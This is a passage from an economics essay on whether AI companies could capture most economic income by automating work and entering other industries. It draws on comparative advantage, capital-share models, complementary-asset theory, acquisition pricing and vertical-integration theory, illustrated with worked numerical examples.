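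A common reply is that people will always have work because of comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a robot can cook 20 meals or give 10 haircuts, while a person can cook one meal or give two haircuts. Each haircut means two fewer meals if the robot gives it, but only half a meal fewer if the person does. It therefore makes sense for people to cut hair as long as robots are scarce.

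The principle is correct, but it implies very little about pay. If there are enough robots to do some of both jobs, and a robot costs $10 an hour, competition brings the price of a haircut down to $1 and a meal to 50 cents. The person gives two haircuts an hour and so earns $2. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a question about why anyone would employ a person if AI could do the job better for less than the cost of the person's food. Comparative advantage implies that someone might, though possibly at a wage too low to live on.

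The barber in this example does well, since $2 buys four meals and an hour of cooking would have produced one. Restrepo proves more generally that AI cannot lower workers' combined wages in a competitive economy, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. Some groups of workers may still lose while others gain.

The proof fails if production needs something else that is scarce. Suppose the owners of robots and data centres bid up the price of land until every meal includes $3 of rent. A meal now costs $3.50, and the barber can't buy one with an hour's pay. Moving to a zone without AI would not help, because people there would pay the same price for land. Restrepo accepts this exception but expects the damage to be limited, partly because AI would also help expand the supply of energy and usable land.

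In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no automation, but people today would be moving from partial to full automation. In the past, when machines have taken over the most expert part of a job, wages in that job have fallen. A worker whose pay has risen because of earlier machines therefore has more to lose than Restrepo's comparison implies.

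Some work may be valuable because a person does it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where audiences care about human effort. Korinek and Suh find that wages could keep growing even when machines could do everything, provided there were enough jobs, such as priest or judge, that a society might decide to keep for people. The number of these jobs matters less than how much customers spend on them. Labour would stay scarce if people spent most of their growing incomes on human performers and carers, but if they were happy with a close machine substitute, a few highly paid athletes would make little difference to the national labour share.

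### Could capital's share rise to 100%?

Philip Trammell, an economist, and Patel, the podcaster who ran the essay contest, make the strongest claim about where this leads. They start from *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, in which Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past because, while capital needed workers, saving by the rich lowered returns and raised wages, which limited income inequality.

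Full automation would remove that limit. Robots would stay useful as their numbers grew, so a shortage of workers would not stop owners from accumulating more of them, and the share of income paid to owners would rise towards 100%. Trammell and Patel define full automation as a state in which capital is abundant and machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute. They allow that people might still work and that wages might even be very high.

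Inequality would then depend on who owns capital, and ownership is much more concentrated than income. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and probably above 0.9 for shares in public companies. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The richest 1% of US households own 54% of shares in public companies, and the poorest half own 1%. Poorer households hold about half their wealth in housing, which would do little to help make robots or run AI.

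Concentrated ownership would make an automated economy very unequal from the start, and inequality would keep growing if the rich continued to save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel expect the difference in returns to last, because the fastest-growing firms are often private and open only to large investors. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. The gap between rich and poor countries would widen too, because poor countries have caught up mainly by putting underused labour to work with imported machines.

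Mowshowitz agrees that this follows from the premises, but doubts Trammell and Patel's unstated premises that people, not AI systems, will keep owning the capital and that courts and governments will keep enforcing property rights through an enormous change in who has power. Those doubts seem reasonable for a forecast about the next century. They also apply to the argument about AI companies, whose shareholders could collect the economy's income only if someone enforced their claim to it.

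Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts the premises about ownership but disputes the economics. Easy substitution makes the capital share rise as capital grows, but that does not mean capital will keep growing. People invest only if the return covers depreciation (the value their machines lose each year) plus the compensation they require for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3% to 5% a year. For the capital share to approach 100%, returns have to stay above that total forever, no matter how many machines there already are.

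In the earlier example, the long-run outcome depends heavily on the hurdle. At an elasticity of 2, the return on capital is 1/9 + (2/9)/√(K/L), which falls from 33.3% towards a floor of 11.1% as capital accumulates. If machines lose 5% of their value a year and savers want a 4% return, the hurdle is 9%, so investing is always worthwhile and the capital share approaches 100%. If machines lose 20% a year and savers still want 4%, the hurdle is 24%. Accumulation then stops at about three units of capital per worker, with a capital share of about 46% and a wage 24% higher than at the start.

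AI hardware may well face the higher hurdle. Albrecht argues that the rapid progress that lets machines replace workers also makes last year's machines obsolete. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, lose 30% of their value a year. A hurdle of about 33% would stop accumulation in the example almost as soon as it began.

But Albrecht's conclusion depends heavily on the example's assumption that technology never improves. If better methods let the same capital and labour produce 2.2 times as much, the return would level off at 24.4% instead of 11.1%, and capital would keep accumulating forever even with the 24% hurdle. Power stations and factory buildings also last much longer than chips. Nobody knows whether AI will raise returns faster than it makes equipment obsolete, and neither essay has evidence that settles it.

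With perfect substitution the return doesn't fall. It stays at 33.3% in the example, so accumulation never stops at either hurdle. A worker still earns 0.67 in the formula, and labour's share of income disappears only as capital accumulates. With three units of capital per worker, the capital share is 60%. Albrecht treats this case separately and overstates its effect by saying that it makes labour worthless no matter how much capital exists.

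The dispute over "for ever" also matters less here than it does to Piketty's theory. The argument about AI companies is that their owners would collect most of the income in the economy, which is possible only if capital as a whole receives more than half. At an elasticity of 2, the capital share passes 50% when there are four units of capital per worker, and capital can reach that level if the hurdle is below about 22%. Albrecht accepts that the share could plausibly rise to 60% or 70% and stop there.

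### Who would buy the output?

Every dollar a firm receives for its output becomes somebody's income, as a wage, a payment to a supplier or a profit. When the labour share falls, more of this income goes to owners, who can spend it on things for themselves or on building more machines. Both kinds of spending create demand, so the common objection that nobody could buy what the machines made if workers had hardly any income is only partly right.

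In Korinek and Suh's illustration, the fully automated economy eventually invests 56% of what it produces, so more than half of all sales would be of equipment, buildings and other capital, and the other 44% would be consumption. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 2, workers would still be among the customers, and each could buy four times as much as before.

But owners don't have to spend their income promptly. *The Plutonomy—AI Edition—and the Coming Crisis*, published by Dollars & Sense, argues that an economy can run on spending by the rich, but that this spending depends on rising asset prices. A fall in share prices would then cut demand directly. In Caballero's account, investment also depends on high valuations, which finance the build-up of capital, and if investors lose confidence too early, the economy returns to its earlier state.

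A serious recession could therefore follow if workers lost their wages faster than owners increased their spending. Many of the models leave out this possibility. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, for example, assumes that the economy always sells everything it can produce, though it acknowledges that a slump caused by job losses is arguably what people fear most. The objection is a good reason to distrust forecasts of a smooth transition, but it doesn't show that full automation is impossible.

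A shift in income from workers to owners could also change which businesses have customers. A discount supermarket sells to people who live on wages, while a maker of transformers sells to whoever is building power stations. The supermarket could fail because its customers had less money, even if no AI company had started selling groceries.

### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel conclude that a high, progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. They want countries to coordinate the tax, because robot factories that don't need local workers can be built anywhere. If capital earned 100% a year, an investor could have twice as much capital in a low-tax country as in a high-tax one within a year by putting the new investment there. A tax on land and other natural resources would not drive anything abroad, but these earn only about 5%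 of world income.

Albrecht replies that workers would bear the cost of a tax on capital. If savers require a certain return after tax, they will build less capital until the return before tax rises enough to offset the tax. With less capital, workers produce less and earn less. International coordination would prevent owners from moving their capital to avoid the tax, but it could not make them save.

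The example supports Albrecht's claim for an economy that still needs workers. With an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of 2, depreciation of 20% and savers who want a 4% return, a 50% tax on owners' income after depreciation means that savers need 8% before tax. The return capital must earn before tax and depreciation therefore rises from 24% to 28%. Capital per worker settles at 1.7 units instead of 3, and the wage is 11% lower. Even if the government gave workers all the revenue, it would replace only about three-quarters of what they had lost.

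If machines can substitute perfectly for workers, the result is reversed. The wage is 0.67 regardless of how much capital there is, so the tax can't lower it, and workers gain whatever the government hands out. Trammell and Patel accept that the economy grows more slowly under the tax. The two sides are mostly describing different economies. Albrecht is right about the decades in which labour still matters, and Trammell and Patel have the better case after that. A government that introduced the tax too early could hurt the people it meant to help.

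Trammell and Patel later added that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving. It would spread spending power but leave ownership of the machines as concentrated as before, and they worry that concentrated ownership would also bring political power.

### Which owners would receive the income

In all these models, capital income goes to the owners of capital, and AI companies are only some of those owners. The formula at the start uses a single K for all capital, including data centres, hospitals and brewery tanks, so a rising capital share does not show which owners have gained.

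Restrepo's model comes closest to an answer. It treats AI as a method for turning computing into work and assumes competitive markets in which nobody earns anything from owning the method. All the income that workers lose goes to the owners of computing capacity, so a company that invented the method but rented its chips would earn nothing. Korinek and Suh add that even computing might earn exceptional returns only until there was enough of it, and then the same returns as any other capital.

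These results follow from assuming competition, so they are not evidence that AI companies will lack market power. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* describes what could happen if an owner collected a rent. In its basic model, a foreign owner keeps reinvesting that rent in local assets and eventually buys the country's entire capital stock. This happens because the model leaves out foreign trade, so the owner has no other use for the money. The outcome is much less certain when trade is included.

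History gives some reason to doubt that AI companies would collect most of the gains. Trammell and Patel note that the profits from a new technology have mostly gone to owners of the things that people use with it. Railway owners, for example, gained less than the people who could now ship their goods cheaply. How capital income would divide among chips, energy, land and AI models depends on which stayed scarce (see "Whether one AI supplier can stay ahead of the others"). But the hospital's buildings and the brewery's brand are capital too, and if AI did all the work, their present owners would have a claim on the income that used to go to staff.

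## What a business has besides its workers

If AI did all the work in a hospital, the hospital's owners would still own it. Premise 2 is that owning it would not protect them, because an AI company could supply everything else a business needs. We can test this premise by imagining that all the employees of a hospital, a supermarket chain and a software firm, including managers, leave permanently and that AI is ready to do their jobs.

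### What remains when the workers leave

| What remains | Hospital | Supermarket chain | Software firm | How a newcomer could get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and equipment | Wards, scanners | Shops, warehouses, fridges | Rented offices and servers | Money; perhaps robots one day |
| Land | A site near patients | Sites near shoppers | Hardly any | Money, if an owner will sell |
| Licences | Permits to treat patients and hold drugs | Permits to sell food and alcohol | Usually none | Time, or buying a firm that has them |
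| Contracts | Insurers, drug suppliers | Food suppliers, landlords | Subscriptions | Negotiation, which AI could do |
| Brand | Local reputation | Reputation for price and quality | Reputation for reliability | Mostly time |
| Customer relations | Doctors who refer patients | Shopping habits | Staff trained on the product | Time, or a much better offer |
| Private data | Patient records | Purchase histories | Customers' files | Time, or customers' permission |
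| A legal person | A body that patients can sue | A company that shoppers can sue | A company that clients can sue | Registration, plus money to pay claims |

AI can create only a few of these things by itself. It can write the software firm's code and could negotiate the supermarket's contracts. Capable robots could also put up buildings and make scanners, so a newcomer could get wards and shops more easily in a fully automated economy than it can today. But nobody can make more land in the middle of a town. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), which classifies the ways organisations use AI, distinguishes generative AI, which is often easy to adopt, from AI that perceives the physical world, which needs equipment and engineers. It describes some of the assets that AI applications depend on as "physical, local and slow to replicate".

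Money can buy most of what a business has besides its workers. Things that take time to build are the hardest to buy. For example, a surgical unit can't have a ten-year record of results until it has operated for ten years. A new unit could offer patients something else, such as a promise to pay for any complication, but that also costs money.

Some of the licences would leave with the workers. A doctor's licence to practise belongs to the doctor, so a hospital without doctors could not legally do most of what it does now, however good its AI was.

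The last item in the table can be worth a great deal, even though anyone can register a company. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) explains why, using the term "accountability assets" for whatever allows someone to check a piece of work, sign it and answer for it later. These assets matter most when work is expensive to check and responsibility is hard to pass on. For example, a bank that wants audited accounts before making a loan has no use for even a flawless audit if no auditor has signed it. A commentary in Fortune (2025) made the same point about outsourcing firms, whose clients pay partly for "someone to blame when things go wrong".

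Hydari and Muzaffar offer a theory with illustrations and no data, but it fits how people buy audits and surgery. The theory doesn't rule out an AI company answering for such work, since an AI company is a legal person and has plenty of money. But a company that answered for surgery, audits and bridges would put all its wealth at risk from lawsuits in any of those trades. It could limit the damage by putting each business in a separate subsidiary, but then a customer could sue only the subsidiary, and the parent's wealth would reassure customers less.

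### Anthropic General Hospital

catboosted's hypothetical hospital in *The Last Company* is a good test of the premise because it needs everything in the table. catboosted is probably right that many patients feel little loyalty to their old hospital, but they also go there for other reasons. An ambulance usually takes them to a nearby hospital, an insurer may pay only for hospitals it has a contract with, and a family doctor may refer them to a familiar specialist. Anthropic would need a site, contracts with insurers and referrals from doctors before patients' loyalty mattered much.

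It would also need permission to open. Many US states require anyone who wants to build a hospital to show first that the area needs one, and existing hospitals can object. In 1977 the Carter administration imposed a similar rule, requiring federal approval for large purchases such as scanners. This sharply reduced the number that hospitals bought.

The records software is the easiest part for AI to supply, but the patient histories it would hold are in other hospitals' systems. Patients can ask for copies, so the new hospital could collect histories one patient at a time, but it would open with very few.

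catboosted's own advice counts against the example. The essay recommends industries that are cheap to enter, and a hospital is among the most expensive businesses anyone could start. A hospital that also hid its link to the AI company, as the essay advises, could not use Anthropic's name, and patients would be choosing between the hospital they know and one that nobody has heard of.

Anthropic could bring much better administration and advice for doctors. If it sold the same model to everyone, the old hospital could have these too, without having to find a site or win over an insurer. If Anthropic kept the model to itself, the old hospital would need a comparable one from elsewhere. Who profits therefore depends on how easily others can get the technology, which is the subject of the standard theory of complementary assets.

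### Who profits from a technology that others can copy

The economist David Teece set out the theory in a 1986 paper. A revised version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, begins with the CT scanner. EMI, a British company that made phonograph records and electronics, developed the scanner and brought it to the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed a lot of training and servicing to use it, which EMI was not equipped to provide. General Electric and Technicare already sold and serviced medical equipment, and they could copy the scanner's essential features once it was on the market. By 1978 EMI had lost its lead. Godfrey Hounsfield of EMI shared a Nobel Prize for the invention in 1979, the same year that the failure of the scanner business led to EMI's takeover by Thorn Electrical Industries.

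In Teece's explanation, two things affect who profits from a technology. The first is how easily others can copy it, which depends on patents, secrecy and how much of the know-how people can write down. The second is who holds the complementary assets, and of what kind. Generic assets, such as a factory that can make any running shoe, are available to anyone and give their owner no advantage. With specialised assets, either the technology depends on the asset or the asset depends on the technology. With cospecialised assets, each depends on the other. Mazda's rotary engine, for example, needed repair shops equipped for it, and those shops needed the engine. When a technology is easy to copy, the profit tends to go to whoever controls the specialised and cospecialised assets. Owners with a complete monopoly over those assets could conceivably take all of it.

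A hospital's owner therefore keeps the gains from AI only if hospitals are scarce. Suppose AI could save each hospital in a region $60 million a year.

| | One hospital within reach | Several competing hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| **One AI supplier** | The two bargain over the $60 million | Most goes to the AI supplier |
| **Several comparable AI suppliers** | Most goes to the hospital | Most goes to patients and insurers |

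Only the top right cell gives the AI company most of the money. In the bottom right cell, hospitals have to pass the savings on through lower prices, much as the rival law practices did in the earlier example. So premise 2 is tied to premise 4, that no rival offers comparable AI. Teece argues that an inventor has time to build or buy the assets it lacks if its technology is hard to copy, but imitators may acquire those assets first if the technology is easy to copy.

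Teece built the theory from cases whose outcomes were already known, and it is easier to identify the scarce asset in hindsight than in advance.

### The assets around an AI model

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, applied the theory to generative AI in 2024. They expected that patents and secrecy would not keep newcomers out for long, but that a few large firms would still dominate because they controlled six complementary assets:

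- the computing systems that train models
- the capacity to run models for users
- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks for measuring performance
- training data that is not public
- feedback from users that improves the model

Newcomers would mostly have to build applications on other companies' models, as app makers do on smartphones. Azoulay and colleagues thought the best hope for open competition was a "rogue" technology giant that gave its models away, and in 2024 the candidate was Meta. By the end of 2023, 30% of new language models from startups and academic groups were built on Meta's Llama or its direct descendants. But Azoulay and colleagues doubted that Meta would keep giving its models away if its interests changed, or that free models would be enough to end the large firms' dominance.

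Later events support much of this. Tech Policy Press cites an estimate by Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but about 4% of the money. People can download open models free, so a low share of the money is to be expected, and the models may still hurt the firms that charge by holding prices down.

Computing has been as important as the theory implies. Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*, which relays a CNBC report, describes Anthropic as reliant on expensive systems supplied by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. Anthropic got to the front of the industry without owning the scarcest asset, computing, and some of its suppliers now own a good part of the company. Google and Amazon both hold stakes worth more than $100 billion.

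The prediction about applications has held up less well. Newcomers did build them, but the AI companies have built them too. Anthropic, for example, has products for law and design firms.

All six assets help a company make and sell AI, but none is much use for opening a supermarket. An AI company with an excellent position in its own market could still enter other markets as an outsider.

### How much capital it would take

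A well-protected technology can still earn its inventor little if the inventor can't use it everywhere. Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, gives the example of Pilkington, a family-owned British glassmaker that in 1959 introduced the float process for making flat glass. By 1974 the process had cut production costs by about 75% compared with the older plate-glass method. Pilkington held strong patents but could not build factories all over the world, so it licensed the process to other manufacturers for 6% of their revenue. Most of the benefit went to those manufacturers and their customers.

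Teece classes AI with float glass as an "enabling technology", one that many industries can build on. He argues that the more industries a technology is useful in, the smaller the share of its value the inventor can keep, because no single firm has the assets to exploit it in all of them. He wrote this before chatbots were good enough to sell, and AI companies can raise far more money than a family-owned glassmaker could.

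Even so, the sums AI companies have raised are small beside what other businesses own. Anthropic priced its share offering in November 2026 to raise about $68.5 billion. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported that OpenAI had raised a record $122 billion in March, and Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reported another $11 billion in November. The three deals total about $200 billion, which is about 0.7% of the roughly $30 trillion in buildings, equipment, software and similar assets that private businesses in the United States own. The $30 trillion figure is based on official estimates from the early 2020s, which leave out land and housing.

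Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue is small compared with the capital other businesses own. Anthropic's sales were running at $81 billion a year on October 31, 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026), and OpenAI's at more than $40 billion in August (PYMNTS, *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears*, 2026). If both companies had no costs and spent all their revenue on other firms' capital, they could buy about 0.4% of the American capital stock each year.

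AI companies have very high costs. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). Anthropic's losses also grew in the third quarter of 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*). Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030. That is more than $100 billion a year, which exceeds its current sales, and it would need additional money for hospitals.

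The United States has about 6,000 hospitals. If a mid-sized one costs $500 million to build and equip, all the money from Anthropic's share offering would pay for 137, with nothing left for chips.

An AI company could get around this by leasing its buildings, borrowing, or paying for acquisitions with its own shares. Anthropic and OpenAI are together worth about $2.65 trillion at their latest valuations. If they doubled their number of shares and the share price stayed the same, they could in principle buy about 9% of the American stock, though their present shareholders would then own only half of the enlarged companies.

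The shortage of capital could also shrink as AI companies grow. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) put the company's third-quarter revenue at $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Two more years at that rate would bring annual revenue to about $10 trillion. That is very unlikely, but full automation is an equally extreme assumption. If the economy grew as fast as it does in some of the models in the previous section, an AI company might raise the capital in time. A shortage of capital would therefore probably slow the takeover of physical industries without making it impossible, and a slower takeover would give the present owners more time to automate their own firms.

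### Buying a business to automate it

Buying an existing firm overcomes most of the obstacles in the table at once. Patwa points out in *AI-Powered Roll-ups Part V* that a firm that already complies with its industry's regulations can bring its licences with it. Roll-ups are companies that buy many small firms in one trade and run them together. Those built around AI have begun buying accounting, property-management and customer-service firms. PYMNTS's *Buy the Firm, Then Rebuild It With AI* explains that they want to keep the customer relationships and replace the work behind them with AI. Patwa thinks the method is less suited to trades such as investment banking, where each deal is different and depends on personal relationships, so starting a new firm may be easier than merging several old ones.

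The trouble is the price. Jay Barney, a management scholar, argued in *Strategic Factor Markets* that a strategy earns unusual profits only if the assets it needs cost less than they turn out to be worth. If everyone can see what an asset will be worth, its seller will ask for that much. Barney applied this to takeovers in *Returns to bidding firms in mergers and acquisitions* (1988). A buyer gains when combining the two firms brings an unexpected benefit, or a benefit unique to that buyer that other bidders don't know about or can't imitate.

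Suppose an accounting firm makes $1 million a year in profit and would normally sell for five times that, or $5 million. AI could add another $1 million a year in profit, which would make the firm worth $10 million at the same multiple.

| Who could achieve the savings | Likely price | Worth to the AI company | AI company's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI company, and the seller doesn't know | Just over $5 million | $10 million | Almost $5 million |
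| The seller and other bidders too | About $10 million | $10 million | About nothing |
| Everyone can add $1 million a year; the AI company can add $1.4 million | Just over $10 million | $12 million | Almost $2 million |

The second row holds even without a rival bidder, because an owner who can subscribe to the same AI has no reason to sell for less than the firm will be worth with it. The last row matches *Strategic factor markets*, a reply to Barney's paper of almost the same title. The reply shows that a buyer can profit when its own resources fit the target better than other bidders' do, even if everybody has the same expectations. The buyer's gain is then limited to its advantage over the next-best owner, and the seller keeps the rest.

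An AI company that tried to buy existing businesses would often face rival bidders. Tower Research's *The AI Services Opportunity Starts at Zero*, which gives an investor's view, warns that private-equity firms already see every service business that comes up for sale and know roughly how to price it. Doug Lawson, a columnist for the accountancy body ICAEW, reports that companies backed by private equity made 19% of purchases of British businesses in 2025, and says this competition is good news for the owners of small firms. The investor Elad Gil, quoted in UX Magazine, argues that an owner can transform a business much faster than a software vendor can. That is probably true, but any buyer would have the same advantage.

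An AI company might have something better, a model that nobody else can use. This is why catboosted wants the company to conceal its progress. Teece also notes that an inventor could buy complementary assets before announcing an invention. In his 2018 paper, he describes Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794, spent his profits on lawsuits against people who copied it, and died poor. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that Whitney could have foreseen that the gin would make cotton cheaper and cotton land more expensive, and could have speculated on both. By the same reasoning, an AI company would buy whatever AI was going to make scarce, perhaps building land or hospital licences, without having to run any businesses.

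Secrecy works best for the first few purchases. People would soon notice if a company set out to buy a large part of the economy, and every later seller would raise the price. The argument in *The Last Company* depends on the buyer keeping its plan secret through thousands of deals.

In *The Intelligence Layer*, the anonymous blogger fullmetalresearcher proposes a cheaper route, in which AI companies take minority stakes in existing firms, as some are now doing through joint ventures. AI companies have computing, models and a few hundred exceptional engineers, but they lack the licences, client relationships and distribution that these firms took decades to build. Clients would keep paying professional fees while the cost of the work fell sharply, and the client, the firm and the AI company would share the difference. The blogger calls this speculative and adds that the AI company's share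 would last only while its model did the work better than an open-weight model that anyone can rent.

### Why software firms are the most exposed

Musk's reasoning about Macrohard is partly sound, because a software firm with no staff has very little that an AI company lacks. It needs no land or operating theatres, and usually no licence. AI companies already have the engineers, computing power and millions of users.

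*Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) explains why even specialised software has become easier to replace. Customers used to buy a complete application for legal work, for example, because connecting separate tools themselves would have cost more. A general AI agent can now do much of that connecting, so customers will pay less to have it done for them. They will still pay for what the agent can't easily assemble, such as a professional's signature, a trail of evidence that would satisfy a court, or the system that holds a company's official records.

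Software firms therefore differ a lot in how easily AI companies could replace them. A good model can summarise contracts in response to an ordinary request, so a firm that sells this service has little protection. A firm that keeps its clients' accounts has more, because it holds years of transactions that auditors and tax authorities rely on, and a mistake in moving them could be expensive. AI may weaken that protection, since an agent that can write software can also help transfer the records to a competitor.

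If an AI company can easily enter an industry, so can other people. A firm that charges $50 a month for contract summaries could lose its customers to Anthropic, to a two-person startup, or to an agent that a customer asks to build the same tool in an afternoon. In the last two cases the old firm still goes out of business, but an AI company earns at most a fee for the use of its model.

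## Whether an AI company earns more by selling AI or by using it

An AI company that could easily enter an industry might still earn more by selling AI to the firms already in it. Premise 3 is that the company would earn more by using the AI itself. Whether that is true depends mostly on how much of the firms' gain from AI the company could collect in fees.

### Two ways to earn from the same industry

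Suppose opticians in one region sell a million pairs of glasses a year. Each pair costs them $100, including the profit their owners need to stay in business, and competition keeps the price at $100 too. Then AI, with robots for the physical work, cuts the cost to $60. The only company that supplies this AI can sell it to the opticians or open its own shops, which would cost an extra $5 million a year for finding sites, getting licences and attracting customers.

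If the company sells its AI to opticians, it can charge them $40 a pair. That brings their cost back to $100, so they are no worse off than before, and the company earns $40 million. If it opens its own shops, it makes glasses for $60 and sells them for just under $100. It again brings in about $40 million, but it spends $5 million entering the market. Selling the AI therefore earns more, though changing a single assumption can reverse the result.

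| Change to the example | Selling earns ($ million) | Entering earns ($ million) | Better course |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 35 | Selling |
| Opticians keep half the saving | 20 | 35 | Entering |
| The AI company's own shops spend $70 a pair | 40 | 25 | Selling |
| A second company sells equally good AI | 0 | −5 | Neither |

Bargaining makes the most difference. The AI company prefers to enter whenever the opticians keep more than $5 of the $40 saving per pair. Opticians who expected this could offer a higher fee. At $37 a pair, the AI company would earn $37 million, more than it would get by entering, and the opticians would keep $3 a pair instead of losing their customers. The AI company may therefore never need to enter, even if it is able to. But hundreds of opticians would have to accept the higher fee, and each would prefer that the others paid it.

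With two equally good AI suppliers, the fee falls to the cost of computing. The opticians' cost falls to $60, and competition among them brings the price down to $60 too, so the whole gain goes to people who wear glasses. An AI company that opened shops would then make no profit on each pair and lose its $5 million.

*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models an AI supplier that competes with its own customers. It assumes a single supplier, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell AI, because a firm that has built its product around one model's features may depend on that model even when others are for sale. The paper acknowledges that software for switching between models may weaken this dependence. The section "Whether one AI supplier can stay ahead of the others" covers how large a lead any supplier has.

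### The single monopoly profit

The reasoning behind the $40 million fee is called the single monopoly profit argument. Robert Bork, Richard Posner and others of the Chicago School used it in the 1970s against the idea that a monopolist gains by moving into its customers' markets. If people will pay $100 for glasses that cost $60 to make, the profit is $40 a pair. A company that already collects that $40 in fees earns nothing more by running the shops itself. Rey and Tirole (2006), in *A Primer on Foreclosure*, add that in the Chicago School's view, independent client businesses can even raise the monopolist's profit, since they may offer more variety or have lower costs.

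The argument holds if the supplier can collect the whole saving, but a supplier rarely knows what its product is worth to each customer. Suppose AI saves half the opticians $60 a pair and the other half $20. A fee of $20 a pair would earn the AI company $20 million from all the opticians, while a fee of $60 would earn it $30 million from the half that save the most. Both are less than the $35 million it could earn by opening its own shops, if those shops achieved the same savings.

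Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, start from the standard pricing formula for a monopolist and apply it to a company whose AI can replace workers:

(P − MC)/P = 1/ε

P is the price of the AI, MC is its marginal cost, and ε is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises 1%. If ε is 4, a quarter of the price is markup, so AI that costs $15 to run sells for $20. A customer who would have paid $30 gains $10. The monopolist also sells less AI than would be best for the economy. In the optician example, a fee of $60 would lead half the opticians to keep their staff instead of buying AI.

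Two firms can also lose some of the profit when each adds a markup. Riordan (2005) lists "eliminating markups" among the main theories of vertical integration, in which one firm operates at two stages of production. Suppose a region has only one optician, and each dollar off the price brings in 25,000 more sales. Before AI, the optician's most profitable price is $120, at which it sells 500,000 pairs and earns $10 million. AI then cuts its costs from $100 to $60 a pair, but a $40 fee brings them back to $100, so it keeps the same price. The AI company earns $20 million and the optician still earns $10 million. A company that owned both businesses would charge $100, sell a million pairs and earn $40 million.

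This is a reason to buy the optician, and customers would benefit from the lower price. But a better contract would achieve the same result. If the AI company supplied the AI at cost and charged a flat fee of $29 million a year, the optician would cut its price to $100 and keep $11 million.

### Selling to firms that compete with each other

Hart and Tirole (1990), in *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure*, found that a supplier can still have a reason to integrate even when it can combine flat fees and unit prices however it likes. This happens when it sells to competing firms that can't see each other's contracts with the supplier.

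Suppose two chains sell all the region's glasses, and neither can still make them without AI. As before, each $1 cut in price adds 25,000 sales. The AI company offers each chain enough AI to make 500,000 pairs, for a fee of $20 million on top of costs. If both sign, a pair sells for $100 and the AI company collects $40 million in fees.

But once the first chain has signed, the AI company can earn more by privately offering the second chain enough AI to make 750,000 pairs. The price then falls to $90. The second chain makes $30 a pair before the fee, or $22.5 million, and the AI company can charge it nearly all of that. The first chain has paid $20 million but now makes only $15 million before the fee. A sensible manager would foresee this and refuse to pay $20 million.

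Rey and Tirole compare this to selling patent licences. If everyone holds a licence, competition destroys the profit from the patent, so an inventor wants to promise to sell only a few, but after selling those is tempted to sell more. Franchises have the same problem, since nobody will pay much for a restaurant franchise if the franchisor may open another one next door.

In Hart and Tirole's solution, the supplier earns only the total its customers would earn if each decided separately how much to make. That total shrinks as more customers compete.

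| Competing chains | Price of a pair | AI company earns by selling ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 40 |
| 2 | $87 | 35.6 |
| 3 | $80 | 30 |
| 10 | $67 | 13.2 |
| 100 | $61 | 1.6 |

An AI company with its own shops avoids the problem, because every pair a rival sold would reduce its profit. It would earn $35 million from entering, no matter how many chains already existed. Selling AI instead would earn slightly more with two chains and much less with ten. This result is the best theoretical support for premise 3, and it applies to trades such as law and accounting, where an AI supplier has thousands of customers who compete with one another.

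But the result depends heavily on secrecy. Rey and Tirole show that if every chain could see every offer, the supplier could keep the full monopoly profit without owning any shops. AI companies publish price lists, but their largest customers negotiate. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s Hard Cap vs OpenAI’s Soft Touch*, relays a report that big buyers promise Anthropic and OpenAI millions of dollars a year in exchange for discounts. A law firm can't easily find out what discount its competitor got. Rey and Tirole point out that a law requiring equal terms for all customers could backfire, since it would rule out the private deals that bring prices down. A supplier that expects to sell for many years may also avoid such deals to protect its reputation.

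Competition among client businesses can reduce a supplier's income in another way. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models a supplier that earns money when firms adapt an AI model to their needs. When the firms compete harder on price, they use less data for this adaptation. The supplier's profit then falls if the firms also compete strongly on quality, and rises otherwise. Conventional models of manufacturers and retailers don't predict the fall.

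### What a supplier gives up by entering

The AI company may be worse at selling glasses than opticians are. Hart and Tirole give reasons why a business might do worse after a supplier buys it. Its manager has less reason to find savings that the parent company will take, and its own share price no longer shows how well it is doing. An AI manager might not need such incentives (see "How large a company run by AI could grow"), but then the opticians could use an AI manager too.

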